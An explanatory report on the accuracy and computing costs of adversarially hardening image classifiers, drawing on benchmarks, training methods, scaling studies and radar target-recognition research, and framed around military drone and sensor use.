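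In this case, an ideal classifier exists, as Yang and colleagues argue one does for photographs. Standard models are accurate because they use a non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues found. The obstacle is a shortage of data, as in the work of Schmidt and colleagues, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions instead of with its square root. Prach and Lampert do not think the problem is this severe for photographs. But they found that more training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that standard models could classify images well from directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation in the data. A robust model cannot use these directions.

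The two camps therefore disagree less about photographs than their papers' titles suggest. For the standard image collections, the evidence favours the view that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Nobody has established whether developers can train one with a feasible amount of data and computing. The theorems allow the data required to be anything from a modest multiple of current datasets to more than anyone could collect. At either end of that range, an army with only a few thousand labelled pictures of a new enemy vehicle would lose accuracy by hardening its detector.

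## How much accuracy hardened image models lose, and what reduces the loss

Theory does not settle how much accuracy a hardened classifier must lose, so the best evidence is how much existing ones lose. VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) compares 186 hardened models from 2018 to 2024 with standard ones. The hardened models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy.

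Papers on hardened models usually report the model's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of a standard model. Bunzel points out that if a hardened model scores 84%, the reader can't tell whether hardening lowered its accuracy by 2 points or 10, and a company might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe in *MixedNUTS* that companies rarely deploy hardened models, which they attribute to the loss of clean accuracy. An army expects more attacks than most companies do, so it might choose differently.

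### The accuracy gap in VanillaBench

Bunzel groups the models by image collection and perturbation budget. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten. In one of the CIFAR-10 groups, the budget limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed 0.5. If the change is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, each number changes by about 2.3 brightness levels, so the attack is generally weaker than one that may change every number by 8 levels.

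| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
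| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The accuracy gap between hardened and standard models can double depending on which standard models are used for comparison. On ImageNet, the average hardened model scores 17.9 points below the best standard model, which scores 91.0%. The gap is only 8.5 points when hardened models are compared with standard versions of the same architectures, which typically score about 83%. About half of the 17.9-point gap therefore comes from weaker architectures rather than hardening. Compared with the median standard model on the public leaderboard, which scores 82.6%, the gap is 9.5 points.

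Bunzel also compared each hardened model with the best standard model available in the year the hardened model was published. This hardly changed the results, because the most accurate standard models date back to 2020 for CIFAR-10 and 2022 for ImageNet.

Which standard model a hardened one should be compared with depends on what the buyer could run instead. If a drone's processor can run only one small network, the accuracy lost to hardening is the gap between the standard and hardened versions of that network. A buyer who can run any network should compare the best hardened model with the best standard one. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models in VanillaBench average 77.9% accuracy on clean images, 13.1 points below the best standard model.

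Some of the averages need caution because Bunzel could not find a published standard score for every architecture and used a related architecture's score in 94 of 184 cases. For WideResNet-70-16, a large network common among hardened models, the substitute score is 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 comparison appears to use the same number by mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, listed as 20.21 points below its match, which implies a standard score of 95.34%. A standard WideResNet-28-10, a smaller network of the same family, scores only about 81% on CIFAR-100. The −17.5 in the table therefore probably overstates the loss. The −14.0 for exact matches is more reliable, though it rests on only ten models.

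The averages also include failed defences. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have robust accuracy below 2%, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. A small five-layer network designed to be provably robust scores only 44.7% on clean images, which explains the largest CIFAR-10 gap that Bunzel reports, 54.8 points.

The standard scores also have problems. They come mostly from Papers with Code, a public leaderboard with only 20 to 22 entries for each CIFAR collection, and from papers with different training and testing procedures. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses a standard score of 96.0%, while RobustBench's standard model scores 94.8%. Some of VanillaBench's figure captions also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no hardened CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%, which agrees with RobustBench.

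### Progress over time and the most robust models

The gap has narrowed, especially on ImageNet. Bunzel gives the average clean accuracy of the hardened models published each year and the best standard score up to that year:

| Year | CIFAR-10, hardened | CIFAR-10, best standard | ImageNet, hardened | ImageNet, best standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 93.6% | – | 80.6% |
| 2019 | 87.0% | 99.4% | 62.6% | 87.5% |
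| 2020 | 84.6% | 99.5% | 60.3% | 90.2% |
| 2021 | 88.4% | 99.5% | – | 90.2% |
| 2022 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 72.6% | 91.0% |
| 2023 | 93.2% | 99.5% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
| 2024 | 91.4% | 99.5% | 77.4% | 91.0% |

The accuracy gap on ImageNet fell from 30 points in 2020 to under 14 in 2024, and the gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 15 to 8. The gaps narrowed partly because standard scores had almost stopped rising, and on CIFAR-10 they had little room left to rise.

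Bunzel's most robust model in every group uses MeanSparse, an operation added to an already hardened network. On CIFAR-10, it raised the network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model because, according to its founding paper, *RobustBench*, new defences might otherwise become adapted to AutoAttack. Such an attack lowered the MeanSparse model's accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the same network's accuracy without MeanSparse. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, MeanSparse similarly seemed to raise robust accuracy from 42.7% to 44.8%, but accuracy was only 42.3% under the adapted attack. MeanSparse's gains therefore look like an artefact of the test, and its ImageNet score may be too high for the same reason.

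At least two groups have reported better models that are not in VanillaBench. Wu, Song and colleagues hardened a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). Wang, Li and colleagues used a method they call AdvXL to train a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024).

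| Images | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet | Most robust in VanillaBench | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

With these models, the gap to the best standard score shrinks to about 4 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 7 on ImageNet. AdvXL's clean accuracy is higher than that of the median standard model on the ImageNet leaderboard, but AdvXL has an advantage in that comparison because few of those standard models had as much training data. Under AutoAttack, the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies a quarter of the images and AdvXL misclassifies 29%, even when the attack stays within the usual small budgets.

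Hardened models also make mistakes unrelated to tiny pixel changes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues generated images that made pairs of leading hardened ImageNet models disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each model's answers matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. People found most of the images fairly easy to classify, and their individual choices matched the majority view of the other participants about 86% of the time. Because the images were selected to expose disagreements, the results don't show how often such mistakes occur in practice.

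### Tuning the TRADES weight

The cheapest way to recover some accuracy is to tune β, the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it for ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy always fell. Wu and colleagues had better luck with a vision transformer trained on 50 million generated images:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
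| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

Lowering β from 6 to 3 improved both clean and robust accuracy. Lowering it further to 2 raised clean accuracy by almost another point and reduced robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. Earlier work on WideResNets had found that a β of 5 gave the highest robust accuracy, so developers can't assume that the best setting for one architecture will suit another. Tuning β doesn't increase the computing needed to run the finished model, but each value that developers try requires a new training run.

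### More data and larger models

Robust classifiers need more training data than standard ones, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for a simple model, and extra data have produced some of the largest accuracy gains in practice. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues hardened the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture with and without additional real images. On RobustBench, the extra images raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 85.3% to 91.1% and accuracy under attack from 57.1% to 65.9%. On CIFAR-100, they raised clean accuracy from 60.9% to 69.2% and accuracy under attack from 30.0% to 36.9%.

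Developers who lack real images can generate them. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, to produce millions of labelled images. Each round of adversarial training then draws mostly on these images and partly on the originals. Wu and colleagues tested different proportions with their smaller transformer, measuring robustness with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
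|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The gain of 17 points in clean accuracy is probably larger than most developers would see, because vision transformers overfit badly on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Still, it is strong evidence that much of the accuracy gap comes from a shortage of data. The method also needs a generator that produces realistic, correctly labelled images, which could be hard to obtain for a newly fielded enemy vehicle.

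Larger models and longer training also help. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 94.4% clean and 71.3% robust accuracy after 2,000 passes through the training data. Tripling the training raised these figures to 94.9% and 72.5%. A larger transformer with five times the original amount of training reached 95.8% and 75.0%, the figures shown in the table of leading models.

In the AdvXL experiments, increasing model size helped more when there was more training data. On the ordinary ImageNet training set of about 1.3 million images, moving from a large transformer to a "huge" one raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD by only 0.2 points. With about 13 million images from ImageNet-21K added, the same change raised it by 2.2 points. More varied images also helped, even without more training samples. When Wang, Li and colleagues added ImageNet-21K but kept the number of training samples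 the same, the large transformer's clean accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.7% to 56.1%.

These remedies reduce the accuracy loss but require more computing power. AdvXL used about 12 times as much training computation as the best earlier model, which scored 78.9% on clean images and 59.6% under AutoAttack. Its developers limited the increase by training first on small images with two-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Larger networks usually take longer to run too, which matters on a drone. A better architecture can sometimes avoid this. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer needs 44% less computation per image than the WideResNet-70-16 and is slightly more accurate, with or without an attack.

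### Combining a standard and a hardened model

Developers can also run a standard model and a hardened one on the same image and combine their answers. MixedNUTS, the method of Bai and colleagues, relies on a difference in how the two kinds of model make mistakes. Hardened models tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, whether or not someone has attacked the image. Standard models under attack are often extremely confident in the wrong answer. MixedNUTS combines them in three steps:

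1. Give the standard model's preferred class a probability of 100%, so that extra confidence under attack gains it nothing.
2. Transform the hardened model's scores to make its confident answers more confident and its uncertain ones less so.
3. Take a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, with at least half the weight on the hardened model, and choose the class with the highest total.

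Suppose that the hardened model has 60% of the weight. For a clean picture of a truck, it gives "car" 45% and "truck" 40%, while the standard model outputs "truck". The totals are 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 = 0.64 for "truck" and 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for "car", so the standard model corrects the mistake. Now suppose that an attack makes the standard model output "aeroplane", but the hardened model gives "truck" 90% and "aeroplane" 5%. "Truck" wins by 0.54 to 0.43. The hardened model's top class wins whenever it leads the next by more than (1 − α)/α, where α is the hardened model's share of the weight. In this example, the required lead is 67 percentage points.

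On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy from 75.2% to 83.1%, while robust accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 41.8%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 93.3% to 95.2% and robust accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.7%. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, with 12% fewer errors on clean images and 2.6% more under attack. These figures are more credible than those for MeanSparse because Bai and colleagues measured robustness with a version of AutoAttack they had adapted to the combined model.

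The combination runs more slowly than the hardened model alone because it needs at least 25% more computation per image, and the device has to store both networks. The extra computation alone would not have produced the gain in accuracy. When Bai and colleagues enlarged a TRADES model to the same size as the combination and kept the same training settings, it did no better than the original.

MixedNUTS requires no new training if both models already exist. Developers attack a small set of images once to find good settings, which took under three hours on one graphics processor for 1,000 ImageNet images. They can then change the balance between clean and robust accuracy with a search that takes seconds on a laptop. An army could therefore favour clean accuracy when it expects few attacks and shift towards robust accuracy when attacks become more frequent.

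### Training methods from 2026

The newest training methods improve accuracy much less than extra data do. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a network classifies correctly but that lie very close to a decision boundary, so that an attack can change their predicted class using less than a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training barely affected the network's robustness, and a suitable attack strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust.

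Their method therefore uses weaker attacks for images near a boundary. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both and blends the attacked copies into one image. Training then pushes the network's output for that image towards a blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. The aim is for small changes to an image to shift the network's output gradually without changing its final answer.

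For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9% compared with ordinary adversarial training. Bunzel reports 93.0% clean accuracy for a standard ResNet-18, so the method narrowed the gap with the standard model from about 10.1 points to 9.3. For the larger WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy barely changed, while robust accuracy rose from 51.0% to 51.8%.

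Wang, Ye and colleagues also compared a version of the method with 11 others and found that it had the highest average of clean and robust accuracy. That average gives equal weight to clean and attacked images, so a buyer who expects few attacks might prefer one of the other methods, which had higher clean accuracy (85.5% versus 82.8%) but much lower robust accuracy (37.2% versus 51.7%).

Other methods from 2026 have narrower benefits. *SORA* (2026) improves a form of adversarial training that takes less computing because it uses one-step attacks. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 57.3% clean accuracy and 18.6% robust accuracy, compared with 49.4% and 15.5% for N-FGSM, another one-step method. The budget was 8/255, twice the usual one for ImageNet, which partly explains the low robust accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*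 (2026) presents an add-on that makes several hardened networks more robust but slightly lowers their clean accuracy, so it doesn't help a buyer who mainly wants accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Extra training images may help less if many of them are atypical or mislabelled. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that attacks make difficult training images disproportionately harder to learn. Late in training, the network starts to memorise the labels of these images, and its robustness on new images falls at the same time. Removing the most difficult images improved robustness, but finding the best number to remove is impractical. Their method instead keeps the images and softens their labels, training the network to be less certain about the harder ones.

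### When attacked data improve clean accuracy

Training on attacked data can also improve clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) did this with a method called AdvProp, which uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. These layers rescale the network's internal values according to their average and spread in a batch of images, and those statistics differ between the two kinds of image. The rest of the network learns from both. Developers discard the layers for attacked images after training, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

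AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading classifier of the time, by 0.7 points. The gains were larger on harder collections. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, and by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. These improvements could be useful on a battlefield, where smoke and poor light degrade images even without an adversarial attack.

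But these results don't show that a model can become robust without losing accuracy, because none of the tests includes an attacker who computes changes against the model itself. Xie and colleagues used attacked images to prevent overfitting, and the finished network processes every image with the layers meant for clean ones. The gain in clean accuracy that Goodfellow and colleagues found on handwritten digits doesn't show it either, because they trained only against a weak one-step attack.

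According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), AdvProp improves accuracy but significantly increases the computation needed for training, and shortening the training to fit an ordinary computing budget severely reduces accuracy. The paper proposes a version that needs less computation and is meant to preserve the accuracy gain.

FreeLB applies a similar idea to text. It makes small adversarial changes to the numbers that represent input words while a language model is being fine-tuned, which can improve the model's scores on ordinary tests of language understanding. The changes act as regularisation, which helps keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely. An enemy trying to fool the model has to change the text itself, and replacing a word can change those numbers far more than FreeLB does.

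## What adversarial training costs in computing power and data

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as standard training, partly because it attacks every training image and partly because robustness seems to require larger networks and datasets. Most methods that recover lost accuracy need even more computation.

### The cost of each attack step

In standard training, each image needs one forward pass through the network to get an answer and one backward pass to work out how the weights should change. Adversarial training with PGD adds another forward and backward pass for every attack step. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation, which is eight times as much for the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used. The measured ratio of training times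 was slightly lower, at 6.9. The hardened CIFAR-10 network took 5,418 minutes to train, compared with 780 for a standard one.

For ten steps the rule gives eleven, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost at nine times standard training. They measure everything in forward passes:

1. A standard round takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the total is 3.
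2. An attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, which halves the cost of its backward pass. Each step therefore costs 2, and ten steps cost 20.
3. TRADES, which they used, takes one forward pass before the attack, two after it, and a backward pass that covers both the clean and the attacked image and costs 4. These add 7.

Ten-step training with TRADES takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, nine times the 3 needed for standard training. Without TRADES, it would take 23, or 7.7 times as much as standard training. The k + 1 rule gives too high an estimate because it assumes that all backward passes take the same amount of computation.

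### Reusing gradients and taking a single step

Shafahi and colleagues removed almost all of this extra training time. Their "free" method uses the same backward pass to update the weights and to compute the image gradient that the attack needs. It trains on each batch of images several times in a row, strengthening the attack and updating the weights each time, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the whole dataset. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, five more than standard training. The network scored 86.0% on clean images and 46.8% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the network trained with seven-step PGD.

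In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reused the one-step attack that Mądry and colleagues had found useless, but started it from a random point within the perturbation budget. Each round of training takes about twice as much computation as a standard one. They also borrowed two general techniques for faster training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. Training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD took six minutes on one consumer graphics card. The original code of Mądry and colleagues took 83 hours on the same hardware, though for a different network.

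Most of that speed-up came from the general techniques. When Wong and colleagues applied them to seven-step PGD, it reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training less than three times faster. With longer training, PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

Newer one-step methods have nearly closed this gap. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than 20 methods, using the same schedule and no extra images. NuAT and LIET were among the best of the one-step methods:

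| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| One step from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |

The robust accuracy of Wong and colleagues' method, in the last row, also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs, compared with less than 0.2 for the other three methods.

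### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly, a problem Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. When they started the attack from the unaltered image instead of a random point, the trained network scored 85.2% on clean images and 0% under PGD. Taking too large a step from a random point had the same effect.

The collapse happens because the one-step attack always changes pixels by about the same amount, so a network can lower its training loss by handling only changes of that size. *SORA* describes a collapsed network that classified images well after a one-step attack of size 6/255 but badly after one of size 2/255. PGD moves in smaller steps, so it finds the smaller changes that fool the network.

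The collapse often happens in less than one pass through the training data, and a test on clean images may not reveal it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with the plain one-step attack and a budget of 12/255 had 80.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A random start did not prevent the collapse at this budget. An army that shortened training this way to meet a deadline could field a detector that passes tests on clean images but has no resistance to attack.

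The simplest safeguard is to attack a small batch of images with PGD during training and stop when accuracy on them collapses. Networks that Wong and colleagues rescued this way had about 71% clean accuracy and 39–40% robust accuracy, much worse than successful training achieves.

The method in *SORA* tries to prevent the collapse by comparing the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, both of which training already computes. If they point in different directions, the loss is changing too irregularly for a large step to be reliable, so the method takes smaller steps. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, it reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% robust accuracy. Two earlier methods designed to avoid the collapse reached only 1.9% robust accuracy there, although both work on CIFAR-10. A fast method that works on a standard collection may therefore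 fail on unusual images, such as those from a military sensor.

Other shortcuts may have similar side effects. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) found that vision and language models became easier to attack when developers saved computation, for example by training on selected data.

### Updating fewer weights

Several methods from 2026 harden a trained model by changing only a small share of its weights, though this saves less computation than the small share suggests. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) proposes SAFT, which runs adversarial training briefly to find the weights with the largest gradients and then updates only those. On CIFAR-10, SAFT updated 3.6% of a vision transformer's weights and reached 41.6% robust accuracy, compared with 41.2% from updating all the weights. Clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Peak memory fell from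 6.55 to 5.58 gigabytes, but training took just as long because SAFT still had to attack every image and compute all the gradients.

Adversarial training takes less computation if the attacks are generated more efficiently. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) work with language models that classify text. They start from a form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal values instead of its input words, in which an eight-step attack takes about two-thirds of the computation. They generate the attacks on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in some of its layers removed. They then use these attacks to train only an add-on to the full model, equal to 0.0118% of its size. Together, the two changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% but make the model moderately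 less robust.

Adversarial training may also take less computation relative to the original training as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates how much computation it takes to bring an attack's success rate below 10% for language models that detect spam. That amount grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6, while the computation for the original training grew in proportion to size. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation for adversarial training. This held when models were trained against a strong attack, but with a weaker one, no model of any size got the rate below 10%.

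### How robustness grows with computing

Bartoldson and colleagues of the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether more computing could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on generated images, using ten-step PGD and TRADES. Each dataset had 5 million to 100 million images, and the networks trained on nearly all of them only once.

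They also varied image quality by using three generators with different numbers of processing steps, which gave seven levels of quality. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score for how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Zero is perfect, and their image sets scored from 35.5 to 1.65. The whole study took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

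From the results Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the TRADES loss. For a network with N weights trained on D images of perfect quality, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

More weights reduce the first term and more images reduce the second, as expected from the theory of robust learning, but both terms shrink slowly. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much.

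The formula's last term, 0.48, doesn't shrink with more computing, so the formula limits robust accuracy to about 90%. Imperfect images raise this term, and with images from the paper's best generator, the limit falls to about 84%. An army that trained on generated pictures of enemy vehicles therefore could not make up for poor pictures by generating more of them.

According to the formula, earlier developers had also used networks that were too large for the amount of data. A network of 79 million weights reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same training computation as the previous leader, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.7%. The largest network, with 366 million weights, reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. Its training used over 10²¹ operations and 300 million different generated images, some more than once.

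Training a network to match people's accuracy on attacked images would take about 10³⁰ operations, by one study's estimate, even with unlimited perfect data. That is several hundred million times the computation used to train the study's best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The estimate extends a formula far beyond any network trained in the study, so it could be wrong by a large factor. But even if it were a thousand times too high, more computing alone would not be a practical solution.

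### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

The predicted ceiling of 90% made Bartoldson and colleagues suspect a problem with the test itself. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions of those images. If people classified all the other images correctly, the three people's average score on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

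Some of the attacked images were ambiguous, and others clearly showed something else. One image of a horse had come to look like a dog. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants made the same mistake as the network.

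A network that mislabels an invalid image, meaning one that people could not recognise either, has arguably not failed. Excluding these images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. They account for a little over a quarter of its errors, and people could still recognise the images behind the rest.

The human figure is rough, partly because all three people worked on the project. They were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the clean ones wrong. Some of the 9.5% they missed must therefore have been hard to recognise before being altered. The attacks also targeted the network, so the study doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed to fool people.

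### Results since 2024

Later work has reduced the resources needed to reach this level more than it has raised the level. Wu and colleagues' 2025 vision transformer reached 75.0%, only 1.3 points higher. This result fits the account of Bartoldson and colleagues, who studied only WideResNets and said that progress would need better architectures and algorithms.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image and then smooth it with a filter that preserves edges, both during training and in use. With a network half the size of the 2024 leader, about 35% of its training computation and 50 million generated images, they reached 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. That test is too easy for a defence that uses randomness, since an attack computed for one sample of noise may fail against the next. A version of the test that averages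 over many samples lowered the figure to 73.0%, slightly below the 2024 result. Clean accuracy was 90.1%, 3.6 points below the 2024 leader's.

Pan and Yao raise a different concern about all these results. When developers train on hundreds of millions of generated images, the training set may effectively overlap with the test set, which would make the networks look more robust than they are. The concern is strongest for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny and fall into only ten classes.

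### Which cost matters for a rich state and for a small drone

Developers choose larger networks to gain robustness, and a larger network needs more computing power every time it processes an image. A state pays for this extra computing for as long as it uses the network, whereas it pays for a training run only once. Adversarial training by itself adds nothing to the recurring cost, since a hardened network runs exactly as fast as a standard one with the same architecture.

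A rich state could easily afford the computation to train a classifier of this kind. The best network of 2024 would take about 39 days to train on a single processor running at the speed implied by the 3,000-year estimate. Training never runs at full speed, but even at a quarter of that speed, a hundred processors would finish in under two days. Military images are larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's, so training on them would cost more, though probably still little for a government that can rent or buy thousands of processors.

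Data and time are more likely to limit such a state. Labelled pictures of a new enemy vehicle may be scarce, and the detector must be retrained whenever the threat changes. If the enemy repaints its trucks every few weeks, each new version of the detector needs another round of adversarial training, which takes up to nine times as much computing as ordinary retraining.

A small drone's processor has to analyse each video frame in time with little power and memory, which limits the size of the network. More training computation doesn't remove that limit, but it can make up for using a smaller network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the most efficient size can be equally robust if it trains on more data, which adds only about 10% to the training computation.

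Shrinking the network further sharply increases the training computation needed. By the same formula, a network a quarter of the most efficient size would need roughly twice the computation, and one a tenth of that size would need roughly 20 times as much. Below about a twentieth, no amount of data would make up for the smaller size. These figures are optimistic because Bartoldson and colleagues left small networks trained on large datasets out of the fit after finding that these networks did worse than the formula predicted.

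One of the smallest networks that Stalder and colleagues trained, without their noise and filter, is about the size a drone might carry. It has about 6 million weights, a sixtieth of the number in the 2024 leader, and was trained on a million generated images. It scored 87.4% on clean images and 58.3% under AutoAttack, compared with the leader's 93.7% and 73.7%. More training would probably narrow the difference, and developers can also compress a larger network after training it, as some do for radar. But a drone that can carry only a network of this size is likely to remain less accurate and easier to fool than a system that can use a data centre, however much its owner spends on training.

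## Costs measured on radar, aerial images and robots

Most measurements of the accuracy gap come from ground-level web photographs of animals, household objects and vehicles. An army is more likely to need a model that recognises vehicles from above, often by radar, after training on a few hundred or a few thousand images. Armed forces publish little about how their systems perform, so the closest evidence comes from open research on radar images, aerial video and small robots. In these tests, the loss of clean accuracy ranges from zero to almost 40 percentage points, depending mainly on the training method and the difficulty of the task.

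### Recognising vehicles by radar

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and in bad weather, when a camera may not. Most public research on recognising vehicles in these images uses MSTAR, a collection from DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It covers ten types of ground vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The standard version has 2,747 training images taken with the radar pointed down at 17 degrees and 2,425 test images taken at 15 degrees.

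Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, adversarially trained two versions of a small radar classifier, one against PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255 and the other against simulated reflectors, objects that an enemy could fix to a vehicle to send back a strong echo. To design the reflectors, they used a physical model of how radar waves bounce off simple shapes and searched for the positions, sizes and strengths that would mislead the classifier most. They did not attach reflectors to a real vehicle.

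| Attack | Standard model | Trained against reflectors | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One reflector | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two reflectors | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three reflectors | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Neither version lost much clean accuracy. Training against PGD added about 39 errors on the 2,425 test images, and training against reflectors added about 17. Each version became much more robust to the attack it had trained against, but a developer who prepares for the wrong attack loses some accuracy and gets little or no protection. The PGD-trained model was almost as easy to fool with reflectors as the standard model, and the reflector-trained model did far worse than the standard model under PGD.

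Reflectors are a more practical attack for a real enemy than PGD, which has to alter the finished image and so usually requires getting into the radar's computer. Tiny pixel changes are also easier to filter out. When Peng and colleagues limited PGD to changes of about one brightness level, it fooled eight standard networks on 42.4% of images on average, but a filter that slightly blurs the image cut this to 5.7%. The same filter reduced a single reflector's success rate only from 53.7% to 43.0%.

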